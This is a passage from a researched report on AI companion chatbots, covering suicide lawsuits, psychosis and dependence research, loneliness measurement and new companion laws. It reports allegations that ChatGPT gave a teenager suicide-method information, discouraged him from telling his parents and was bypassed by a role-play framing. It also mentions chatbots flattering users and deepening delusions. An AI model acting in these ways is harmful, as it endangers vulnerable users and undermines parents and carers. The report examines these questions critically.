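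In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true when they decide whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence about what had caused Sewell's death.

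### Raine v. OpenAI and later cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April at age 16. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it within a few months. They allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his parents and helped him draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

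OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he also got information from a suicide website and another AI service. The company says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be writing about a character. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him.

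Much of what both sides claim could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still, in other messages, make someone less likely to call it. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed either, since a bad reply is most likely to harm people at risk. The case is ongoing, and no court has found that ChatGPT caused or contributed to Adam's death.

Many more cases have followed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits, adding to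 a dozen earlier ones. Many of the earlier cases are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A court could rule for them on that charge by comparing what the company knew with what it told parents, without deciding whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. Even if the states win, the case might therefore provide more evidence about OpenAI's conduct than about how chatbots affect mental health.

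### Cause, trigger, new theme or help

The claim that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people has the least support. Bergson and colleagues identified only three such patients, and each could have had an undetected vulnerability. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

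A chatbot could more plausibly act as a trigger or amplifier in people already at risk. It is available all night, so people may lose sleep using it, which can worsen mania and psychosis. It may also affirm a belief that the person still half doubts. The Vanderbilt cases fit this account, as most of the patients had a psychiatric history and many were in their first psychotic episode. But doctors take a detailed history when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to record chatbot use then.

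In some cases, AI may only be a new theme for a familiar illness. People with psychosis often build delusions around the technology of their time. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that their phones or social media were reading their thoughts. At Vanderbilt, another 28 patients had delusions that featured AI even though their records mentioned no chatbot use. AI seems to have supplied the content of their delusions without any conversation. This explanation works less well when a chatbot has helped to develop the delusion over thousands of messages, because radio and television could not reply to a person's ideas and elaborate on them.

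Chatbots may also prevent harm. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty, or 3%, said without being asked directly that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract makes the milder claim that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Those accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they have the same weakness as case reports that blame a chatbot, because nobody can know what the 30 students would have done without Replika. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. The survey could not include anyone who had died, and it would have missed people who quit the app because it made them feel worse. The 3% is a share of students who already used Replika, so it does not mean that giving the app to 100 suicidal people would save three.

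### Why national figures could miss a real effect

Chatbots' effect on suicide could be too small to see in national statistics. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide in a typical recent year, and the total rose by more than 1,000 between 2021 and 2022. If chatbots contributed to 200 additional deaths a year, the total would rise by 0.4%, too little to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. Preventing 200 deaths would be just as hard to detect, and if chatbots prevented 200 deaths and contributed to another 200, the total would not change.

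Hospital figures have similar problems. AI psychosis is not a diagnosis, so hospitals record these patients under schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or unspecified psychosis. Chatbot use has also spread over several years, so there is no single date at which to look for a jump, and drug use, the economy and access to care changed over the same period. The lack of a visible rise is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against one that harms a few hundred people a year.

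### What a case-control study would need

A case-control study is better suited to a rare outcome. Researchers start with people who have become ill (the cases), find similar people who have not (the controls), and compare how many in each group had been exposed to the suspected cause. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Heavy chatbot use before the illness | No heavy use | Total |
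|---|---|---|---|
| People with a first psychotic episode | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Controls | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The odds of heavy use are 60 to 240 among the cases and 30 to 270 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, so heavy use would be associated with more than double the odds of psychosis. A ratio below 1 would suggest that chatbots protect people.

The hardest problem would be establishing whether heavy chatbot use came before the illness. Psychosis often develops over months, and people who are already becoming ill may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend more time with a chatbot as a result. Researchers would need dated chat logs, and would have to compare use before the earliest symptoms rather than before the hospital admission. Logs would also reduce recall bias, since families searching for an explanation are likely to remember more chatbot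 use than other families.

The controls would have to come from the same population as the cases and resemble them in age, earlier mental illness, drug use and isolation. For suicide, researchers would need relatives' permission to examine the dead person's devices, and equally detailed records from living controls. The people reading the logs should not know which users became ill.

Such a study would also have to be large. If one in ten controls were a heavy user, researchers would need about 280 cases and 280 controls for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If only one in a hundred controls had the dangerous kind of use, they would need about 2,400 of each. The two health-record searches together found 39 patients with delusions or psychosis, so several hospital systems would have to pool their cases and start asking every new patient about chatbots.

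## What the scales for loneliness, dependence and wellbeing measure

The loneliness questionnaires in this research are old and well tested, but psychologists wrote them before many people could use chatbots for company. The scales for dependence on chatbots are new, and many mix emotional need with heavy use or trust in the chatbot's answers. Researchers can use scores from these dependence scales to compare groups within a study, but not to establish how many people are addicted to chatbots.

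### How researchers measure loneliness

The usual standard is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which dates from 1978. In the current version, people rate how often they have each of 20 feelings, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Examples are feeling that nobody really knows them, or that others are around them but not with them. Researchers reverse the scores for positive items, such as feeling part of a group of friends, so a higher total means more loneliness. Totals run from 20 to 80. No item contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. The psychologist Daniel Russell tested this version on students, nurses, teachers and older people. The older people's scores correlated at about 0.7 with their scores a year later, so the scale seems to measure something fairly lasting.

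Most chatbot studies use shorter forms. Fang and colleagues used eight items in their four-week ChatGPT trial and averaged the answers. Participants began with an average score of 2.22 on a scale of 1 to 4, which the researchers describe as moderate loneliness. An even shorter form, designed for telephone surveys of older Americans, has three items: lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

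Loneliness scores depend on the period that the questions cover. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed answers to the three items about the previous two weeks, while De Freitas and colleagues asked three similar questions about how people felt at that moment. The share of people counted as lonely also depends on the cut-off. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* reports that nearly half of UK adults feel lonely at least occasionally, but only about one in ten feel lonely often or always.

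AI companions also make the item about lacking companionship ambiguous, because the standard scales give no instruction on whether to count an AI. A man who talks to Replika every night may count it and report that he never lacks companionship, which would lower his loneliness score even if he saw no more of other people than before. Another man with the same habits might count only people. Some of the difference in scores between companion users and others could therefore come from how they read the question.

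Fang and colleagues measured contact with people separately, using the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which was designed for older adults. Their participants had an average age of 40. People report how many relatives and friends they hear from at least once a month, can confide in and could call on for help. Someone who used to see three friends every week and now sees each of them once a month would get the same score as before. The scale is therefore better at detecting a lost friendship than a gradual loss of everyday contact, and social displacement might take that gradual form after four weeks.

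### Better after every chat, lonelier by December

Momentary and lasting loneliness can move in opposite directions. Suppose Ines talks to an AI companion every evening for a year. She rates her loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after each chat. Four times a year she also completes the full UCLA scale in the morning, when the effect of the last chat has worn off.

| | January | May | September | December |
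|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a chat (0–100) | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| After a chat (0–100) | 32 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| UCLA scale (20–80) | 42 | 46 | 50 | 54 |

A user's momentary loneliness could fall by 8 points with every chat and still be higher after a chat in December than before one in January. A researcher could correctly report a consistent drop in loneliness by averaging the changes across all her chats, or a 12-point rise by comparing her UCLA Loneliness Scale scores over the same period.

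If the 8-point relief lasts for two of her 16 waking hours, it lowers her average loneliness that day by only one point (8 × 2/16). Over the year, her loneliness before a chat rises by 18 points on the same scale.

These scores don't show why Ines became lonelier. She may have started skipping choir to talk to the companion. Or the choir may have closed in March, and she would have been even lonelier without the chats. The opposite pattern is also possible. A shy user might find each practice conversation with the companion uncomfortable but have more friends by December.

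### What counts as wellbeing

The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, which Rong Su, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published in 2014, covers much more than mood. It has 54 statements, three on each of 18 topics, including support from others, learning, a sense of purpose, optimism and satisfaction with life. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Using data from more than 3,000 Americans, Su, Tay and Diener tested whether the statements grouped together as intended and whether scores matched those on established wellbeing scales, but they did not design the inventory to detect harm from a technology.

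The Character.AI surveys by Zhang and colleagues measure wellbeing with six statements, which match only six of the inventory's 18 topics. Three of the statements concern loneliness, support or belonging, so half of the wellbeing score is about social life. That helps explain why people with more close relationships scored so much higher. It also means that companionship users could have scored lower because they were lonelier, even if they were about as satisfied with life as anyone else. Reporting the two halves separately would show whether this was so.

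### Dependence and problematic use in the ChatGPT trial

To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues adapted the "craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale, a nine-item questionnaire about dependence on other people. They reworded the items to refer to the chatbot instead of a person. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how distressed they felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it.

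The researchers measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items cover preoccupation with ChatGPT, loss of control over using it, and harm to the rest of life. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reports that the scale's developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Answers to the items were consistent with one another and fairly stable when people repeated the questionnaire, and people with higher scores used ChatGPT more and were more depressed. These are reasonable first checks, but psychiatrists don't recognise problematic ChatGPT use as a disorder, so high scores can't be compared with a diagnosis.

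Scores in the trial were close to the minimum of 1. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20, so at least 80% of the answers on problematic use must have been the lowest available. Scores this low can hardly fall, so the trial had little chance of detecting a version of ChatGPT that reduced dependence. The researchers also took their starting measurements after a week of use, because people cannot report needing a chatbot they have not yet tried. The starting scores therefore included any dependence that formed in the first few days.

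The associations with heavier use were small too. In the first version of the paper, people whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.10 points higher on emotional dependence and 0.03 points higher on loneliness. These differences are about 0.14 and 0.04 standard deviations of the starting scores. The association with loneliness, which drew headlines about lonely heavy users, was therefore much weaker than the association with dependence, even before allowing for reverse causation.

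### Scales borrowed from smartphones and fast food

Many other studies measure dependence by rewording older scales. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from questionnaires about social media, smartphones and computers. One study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes a scale for Chinese schoolchildren that researchers made by replacing smartphones with AI in a ten-item questionnaire. The researchers did not assume that problematic smartphone use and problematic AI use were the same. But a reworded scale can find only the kinds of trouble that the original was written to detect, so one based on smartphone use may miss people's reliance on AI for comfort,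 such as after a death.

A scale's name does not reliably indicate what its questions measure. Dagnino and colleagues compared what each study set out to measure with the questions it used. Of the six studies on psychological and emotional dependence, only one used questions mainly about dependence. Four used questions about addictive behaviour, and one was mixed or unclear. In another study, a single "AI dependence" score combined finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend and preferring it for finding information. A harmless preference for looking things up with ChatGPT would therefore raise a person's dependence score.

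The eight-item scale in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* has the same problem. It includes loss of control and emotional dependence, but also avoiding academic work and thinking less independently. A student who has ChatGPT write his essays could get the same total as one who cannot sleep without talking to it. The scale's internal consistency was excellent, at 0.91 out of a possible 1, which means people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. High consistency does not show that the items measure one condition, or that the condition is addiction.

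These choices affect estimates of how common dependence is. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and another in which 33% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates had addictive patterns of use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had heightened attachment to it. The definitions differ as well as the populations, and the student figures include a lot of use for schoolwork. None of these percentages is an estimate of how many people depend emotionally on an AI companion.

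### Do "addiction" and "attachment" fit chatbots?

Psychiatrists recognise some addictions that involve no drug. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. Neither includes a disorder for chatbot use.

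Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or can no longer function. A 2026 critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that researchers had established neither addiction nor attachment to chatbots. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* graded 22 empirical records on AI use and dependence, rating 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate.

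Other researchers reply that some users describe the signs of addiction that clinicians look for. UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that a University of British Columbia team compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction. The standard list is preoccupation, using the activity to change one's mood, needing more of it, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. The team argues that chatbots encourage addiction by granting almost any request instantly. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) also points to withdrawal-like symptoms when companion services shut down, and says the risk is concentrated among heavy users, who are often isolated.

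Forum posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop, though some posters may use "addicted" as loosely as people do about television. Sceptics are right to ask for evidence of impairment, but most existing studies surveyed students or other ordinary users, so they would include few people with a severe problem even if such people exist.

Distress after losing an AI companion is the most disputed evidence of dependence. It could be withdrawal, but it could also be grief, which people feel when a dog dies without being addicted to the dog. A programmer who loses ChatGPT the night before a deadline may be distressed because they need it to finish their work. To tell these reactions apart, the 2026 editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. It suggests testing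 whether this predicts lasting distress or disruption better than the strength of the bond or a general reliance on AI, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

The case for "attachment" is stronger if the word means only a close bond, such as the closeness to Replika that users report, according to Harvard D3. In attachment theory, however, an attachment figure must provide both comfort in distress and the confidence to go out and do things. Many users turn to chatbots in distress, but there is much less evidence that chatbots make them more confident elsewhere in life. A rating of closeness does not test this.

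Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale with 1,259 people. It measures emotional closeness to an AI separately from using it in place of human contact and from treating it with moral consideration. A user could score high on closeness and low on replacing people, which would be no obvious cause for concern. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 review of what happens when people lose AI companions, found that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

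On present evidence, "emotional dependence" is a fair name for a questionnaire score about needing a chatbot. Calling it "addiction" requires proof of lost control and lasting harm, which so far comes mainly from individual accounts. People can need help, and be treated, before psychiatrists agree on a name for the problem. Vasiliu describes a single case, a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, and whose sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and excluded romance, and he improved over the next ten days.

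### Five kinds of user behind one average

Sahandi and Banks show how much an average can obscure differences between users. They reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and United Kingdom who used AI for social purposes. Software identified five profiles of people who gave similar answers on five measures: how useful they found the AI, how enriching the exchange was, how in tune they felt with it, how far they thought it could feel, and how much it seemed part of themselves. Both scores in the table run from 1 to 7.

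| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Closeness and care felt through the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.52 | 4.20 |

The people with the strongest bond with the AI were the least lonely, and those who treated it most like an object were the loneliest. An average across all 467 people would hide both groups. But the profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% for closeness and care. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet an immediate need for connection without resolving a wider lack of human contact.

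Part of that contrast may come from the questions. People rated closeness and care by how interacting with the AI affected them, so someone who had just described a warm bond with it would naturally score high, whereas the loneliness questions concerned life in general. The most bonded group also contained only about 30 people. It averaged 6.95 out of 7 for both usefulness and enriching exchange, so some members may tend to choose the top of any scale, although the group gave a middling 3.94 for whether the AI could feel. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether the bond relieved loneliness or contented people form warmer bonds.

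### Who counts as a user, and who answers

In that survey, 75% of people named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion, and 20% named a dedicated companion app. About 41% described it as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, while 9% called it an assistant or collaborator. Other studies define a companion user as anyone who uses Character.AI, or anyone who has used a chatbot when lonely. Two studies of "companion users" can reach different results because their participants are different kinds of users.

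Time spent is no easier to compare. People in the profile survey reported an average of 5.5 hours of chat a week, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours, so a few very heavy users pulled the average up. People are poor at estimating such figures, and although records help, they are not exact either. Fang and colleagues had to estimate the length of text conversations from the messages exchanged. Even accurate hours would not show why people used the chatbot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of coping with distress for another.

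Most samples come from websites that pay people to take part in studies. In the ChatGPT trial, 2,539 Americans enrolled through one such site and only 981 (39%) finished. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row or returned surveys late, which could have removed both bored and struggling participants. Of those who finished, 72% had never used a companion chatbot. Phang and colleagues surveyed existing ChatGPT users, but their questionnaire appeared only on the ChatGPT website, and the voice feature they were studying had at first been available only on phones.

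The large trials took place in the United States and United Kingdom, while the dependence studies cover more countries. Of the 37 in the review by Dagnino and colleagues, 17 came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines. Twenty of the 37 used college or university students. The best evidence on loneliness therefore comes from Western adults, while much of the evidence on dependence comes from Asian students, many of whom use AI for coursework. Researchers cannot safely combine these two bodies of evidence into one account of a typical user. Nearly all of the research also leaves out younger children, and a scale written for adults may not work for a nine-year-old.

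### Many tests and a moving target

Studies that test many outcomes will find some differences by chance. The ChatGPT trial compared two voice versions with text, and two kinds of set topic with free conversation, on four outcomes, which makes 16 tests. If none of these choices had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one test would be significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95^16). The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results. But they also explored dozens of other associations, including one between greater loneliness and an AI voice of the opposite gender to the user's. They rightly present these as ideas for further research.

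The product may also have changed by the time researchers publish a result. The trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. A finding about needing company from a chatbot may well apply to newer models even if a finding about one voice or style of reply does not. Readers can't tell which findings still apply unless someone repeats the study on a newer model.

### What better measurement would include

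The cheapest improvement would be a national survey that repeats the same questions every year, as governments do for employment. It should ask about specific acts, such as talking to a chatbot when lonely, without using the word "companion", and let analysts decide which acts count as companionship. It should also ask about loneliness twice, once counting AI as company and once not. Researchers would need about 6,700 people in each survey, somewhat more than the 5,119 in Pew's, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in companionship use from 4% to 5% of adults.

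Dependence scales should give separate scores for missing the chatbot, relying on it for tasks, failing to cut down, and harm to work or relationships. Researchers could check reports of harm by asking a relative or friend. They should also conduct clinical interviews with some high and low scorers to find out whether a high score identifies people who need help.

Researchers should also link survey answers to usage records, across several services where possible, since someone who leaves ChatGPT may have moved to Replika. Short questions sent to people's phones at random moments would record how they feel in the hours between chats, which before-and-after ratings miss.

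Trials should run for a year or more and name one main outcome in advance. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* calls large-scale and longer-term evidence "rare but growing". A large part of the difficulty is the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect *d* between two equal groups, a trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. An effect of 0.1, about the size of the change in loneliness when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, requires about 1,570 people per group. If only 39% finished, as in the ChatGPT trial, researchers would have to enrol about 8,100 in total. Measuring each person repeatedly would reduce that number somewhat.

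Few people would agree to avoid chatbots for a year, but researchers could offer isolated adults a companion either immediately or after a 12-month wait, and compare the groups before the second group starts using it. Among existing users, they could randomly vary a feature such as memory or a daily time limit. The companion's maker would probably update it during the year, so researchers would need to record every version and recruit people in stages to tell changes in the users from changes in the software.

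## Why economic and geopolitical effects get more attention

Poor measurement is one possible reason AI's social effects get less attention than its economic and geopolitical ones. Other proposed reasons are that nobody lobbies for lonely people, that rivalry between countries makes delay look dangerous, and that most social harm is private and gradual. These ideas come from general research on politics, and applying them to AI companions is partly conjecture. They also have to account for the attention policymakers already give to social effects. US federal documents mention unhealthy reliance on AI more often than harm to workers, and US states enacted 16 chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026.

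### Statistics that arrive every month

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that officials notice problems through routine indicators, sudden events and complaints about existing programmes. The economy has many routine indicators. The US government publishes employment and trade figures every month and output figures every quarter, and its Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. AI companies also publish their own figures, such as Anthropic's Economic Index and OpenAI Signals. Each release gives journalists a new number to report.

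Social statistics exist too. An annual American survey records whom people spend time with, and Britain regularly measures loneliness. But neither was designed to show how chatbots affect friendship or loneliness. Companies hold much of the missing information and guard it closely, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

Regular statistics are probably a better explanation for why economic stories keep appearing than for why a subject first becomes news. Lawmakers began regulating AI companions before they had alarming figures to respond to. New York passed its first companion law in spring 2025, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 that October, two weeks before OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning or strong attachment. Economic coverage also began without good data,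 since the unemployment rate cannot show which jobs AI has removed.

Attention to a problem can also lead governments to measure it. They developed modern unemployment and national income statistics largely because the Depression of the 1930s had alarmed them. Something similar could happen with chatbots. JCOTS describes a bill in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act, that would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect children's mental health. The bill would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.

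### Who lobbies, and for whom

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Chipmakers, trade unions and defence ministries all employ people to press their case. A person who has become slightly lonelier because of a chatbot has little reason to join a campaign, and may have few contacts to organise with.

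This explanation predicts that companies will weaken companion laws, and there is some evidence that they do. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for instance by exempting smart speakers and video games. Fortune (2025) reported that technology companies and their leaders were setting up political funds to fight AI regulation. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, claimed that these companies had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in one state after another.

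California's next bill, SB 1119, changed substantially during negotiations. The July 2026 version required annual independent audits and gave researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Trade associations objected that the bill's duties were burdensome. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a first audit by 2029 and another every two years, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032, and drops the researchers' access. Lobbying may not explain every change, but removing that access keeps useful evidence from researchers.

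California legislators took up AI companions despite the lobbying. The bill passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it, after working with Common Sense Media on a ballot measure that the two later dropped. Parents were also well organised, through groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction.

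Lonely adults have no equivalent group, and ten of the 16 laws enacted in 2026 have specific provisions for minors. That fits Olson's theory, but it may also reflect American law, which gives legislators more freedom to restrict what children see. If the same restrictions applied to adults, courts might strike them down as limits on free speech.

### Rivalry between states

Officials who think losing an AI race would be dangerous are likely to see a risk in any rule that slows their own companies. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order discouraging states from passing onerous AI laws, to keep the United States dominant in AI. The order made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors as a result. Rivalry may therefore have narrowed state laws on AI companions, leaving adults less protected than they might otherwise have been.

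China is the main counterexample, because it has made national rules for AI companions even though it is the United States' chief rival in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft rules as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, from controlling online content to dealing with wider social risks. The government does not seem to think the rules conflict with its other aims. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists national security among their purposes, alongside citizens' rights and the healthy development of the industry.

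Rules on chatbots that flatter children would hardly affect a race to build better chips or military systems. Rivalry explains why those subjects get so much attention, but it explains a lack of attention to companions only if attention to one reduces attention to the other. This is possible because legislators have limited time, but there is little sign of it in the states. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes legislatures working on chatbots, AI in the workplace and AI-caused catastrophes at the same time.

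### Harm that is private and gradual

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much it would have to give up to solve it, and loses interest. He thought this was most likely when the problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many others. AI companionship fits both conditions, since most users seem to come to little harm and many enjoy the product.

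Such a cycle can start with a suicide, but not with someone calling a friend less often. If visibility matters, we would expect laws to deal mainly with crises and health and consumer agencies to oversee them. This is largely what has happened. SB 243 requires companies to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. Fines under New York's first law go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer agency, is running the federal inquiry into companions. None of these measures requires companies to find out whether users see less of their friends.

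Legislators have paid some attention to gradual harm. California's new law limits how long children can chat each day and requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. A Virginia bill would have required companies to look for emotional dependence in users of any age, but the legislature sent it for further study.

There is less evidence that people blame social harm on personal choice. When Newsom signed California's new laws on chatbots and social media, he blamed the technology and said of parents, "Can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms." Politicians may be more likely to blame personal choice when a 40-year-old spends every evening with Replika, but this is a guess.

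Of the four explanations, visibility best fits the recent rise in attention to AI companionship, because that attention followed deaths and lawsuits, and the laws deal mostly with similar cases. Visibility is a weaker explanation for the prominence of economic news, since AI can also change jobs gradually. Regular statistics and organised interests explain that prominence more convincingly.

### What the new rules require

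The table lists the main laws and inquiries on AI companions. California law defines a "companion chatbot" as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with some exceptions, so a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT may count.

| Measure | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm protocol for all users; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | In force; duties towards minors due to end on 1 January 2027 |
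| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Risk assessments, time limits, parental controls and limits on chatbot behaviour for under-18s | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York, first law | Suicide and self-harm protocol; regular notices that the companion is not human | In force |
| New York, second law | Ban on 12 categories of "unsafe" features for under-18s | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
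| FTC information orders | Seven companies must describe their products, users and safety testing | Issued September 2025; no findings reported by August 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | National rules for services that imitate people and sustain emotional interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 |

Under SB 243, a company must have a procedure to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

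Adam's Law is much stricter. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbots send no push notifications. Memory of past chats is also off by default, though the rules are looser from age 16. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in children or flattering them excessively.

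Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is a little weaker. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. If the company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves as a result of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

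The two Californian laws also seem to leave a six-month gap in protections for children. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a date, so those duties will probably end on 1 January 2027, when most new Californian laws take effect. The protections that replace them start on 1 July. Unless legislators intervene, neither law will require break reminders for children or measures against sexual content during the gap. The suicide protocol will continue to apply to everyone.

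New York's first law covers adults as well as children. AI companions must state that they are not human at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The second law forbids companions from telling children that they are real people, flattering them or encouraging secrecy. LaCasse adds in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must check users' ages and then delete the data. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear when ordinary friendliness becomes a violation.

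The FTC has ordered companies to explain how they test whether their chatbots are safe as companions, how they limit harm to children and what they tell parents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the orders also require detailed usage data, and that such inquiries often take years to produce a report. The subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 belong to a separate consumer-protection investigation, so they don't mean the companion inquiry is over. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved a bill with crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

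Five Chinese agencies issued the country's rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, the authorities were concerned about emotional dependency and psychological harm. Just Security explains that the rules apply to services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating, and exempt ordinary customer service and question-answering tools. The earlier draft would have required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when someone spoke of suicide.

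### Did young victims move legislators more than statistics?

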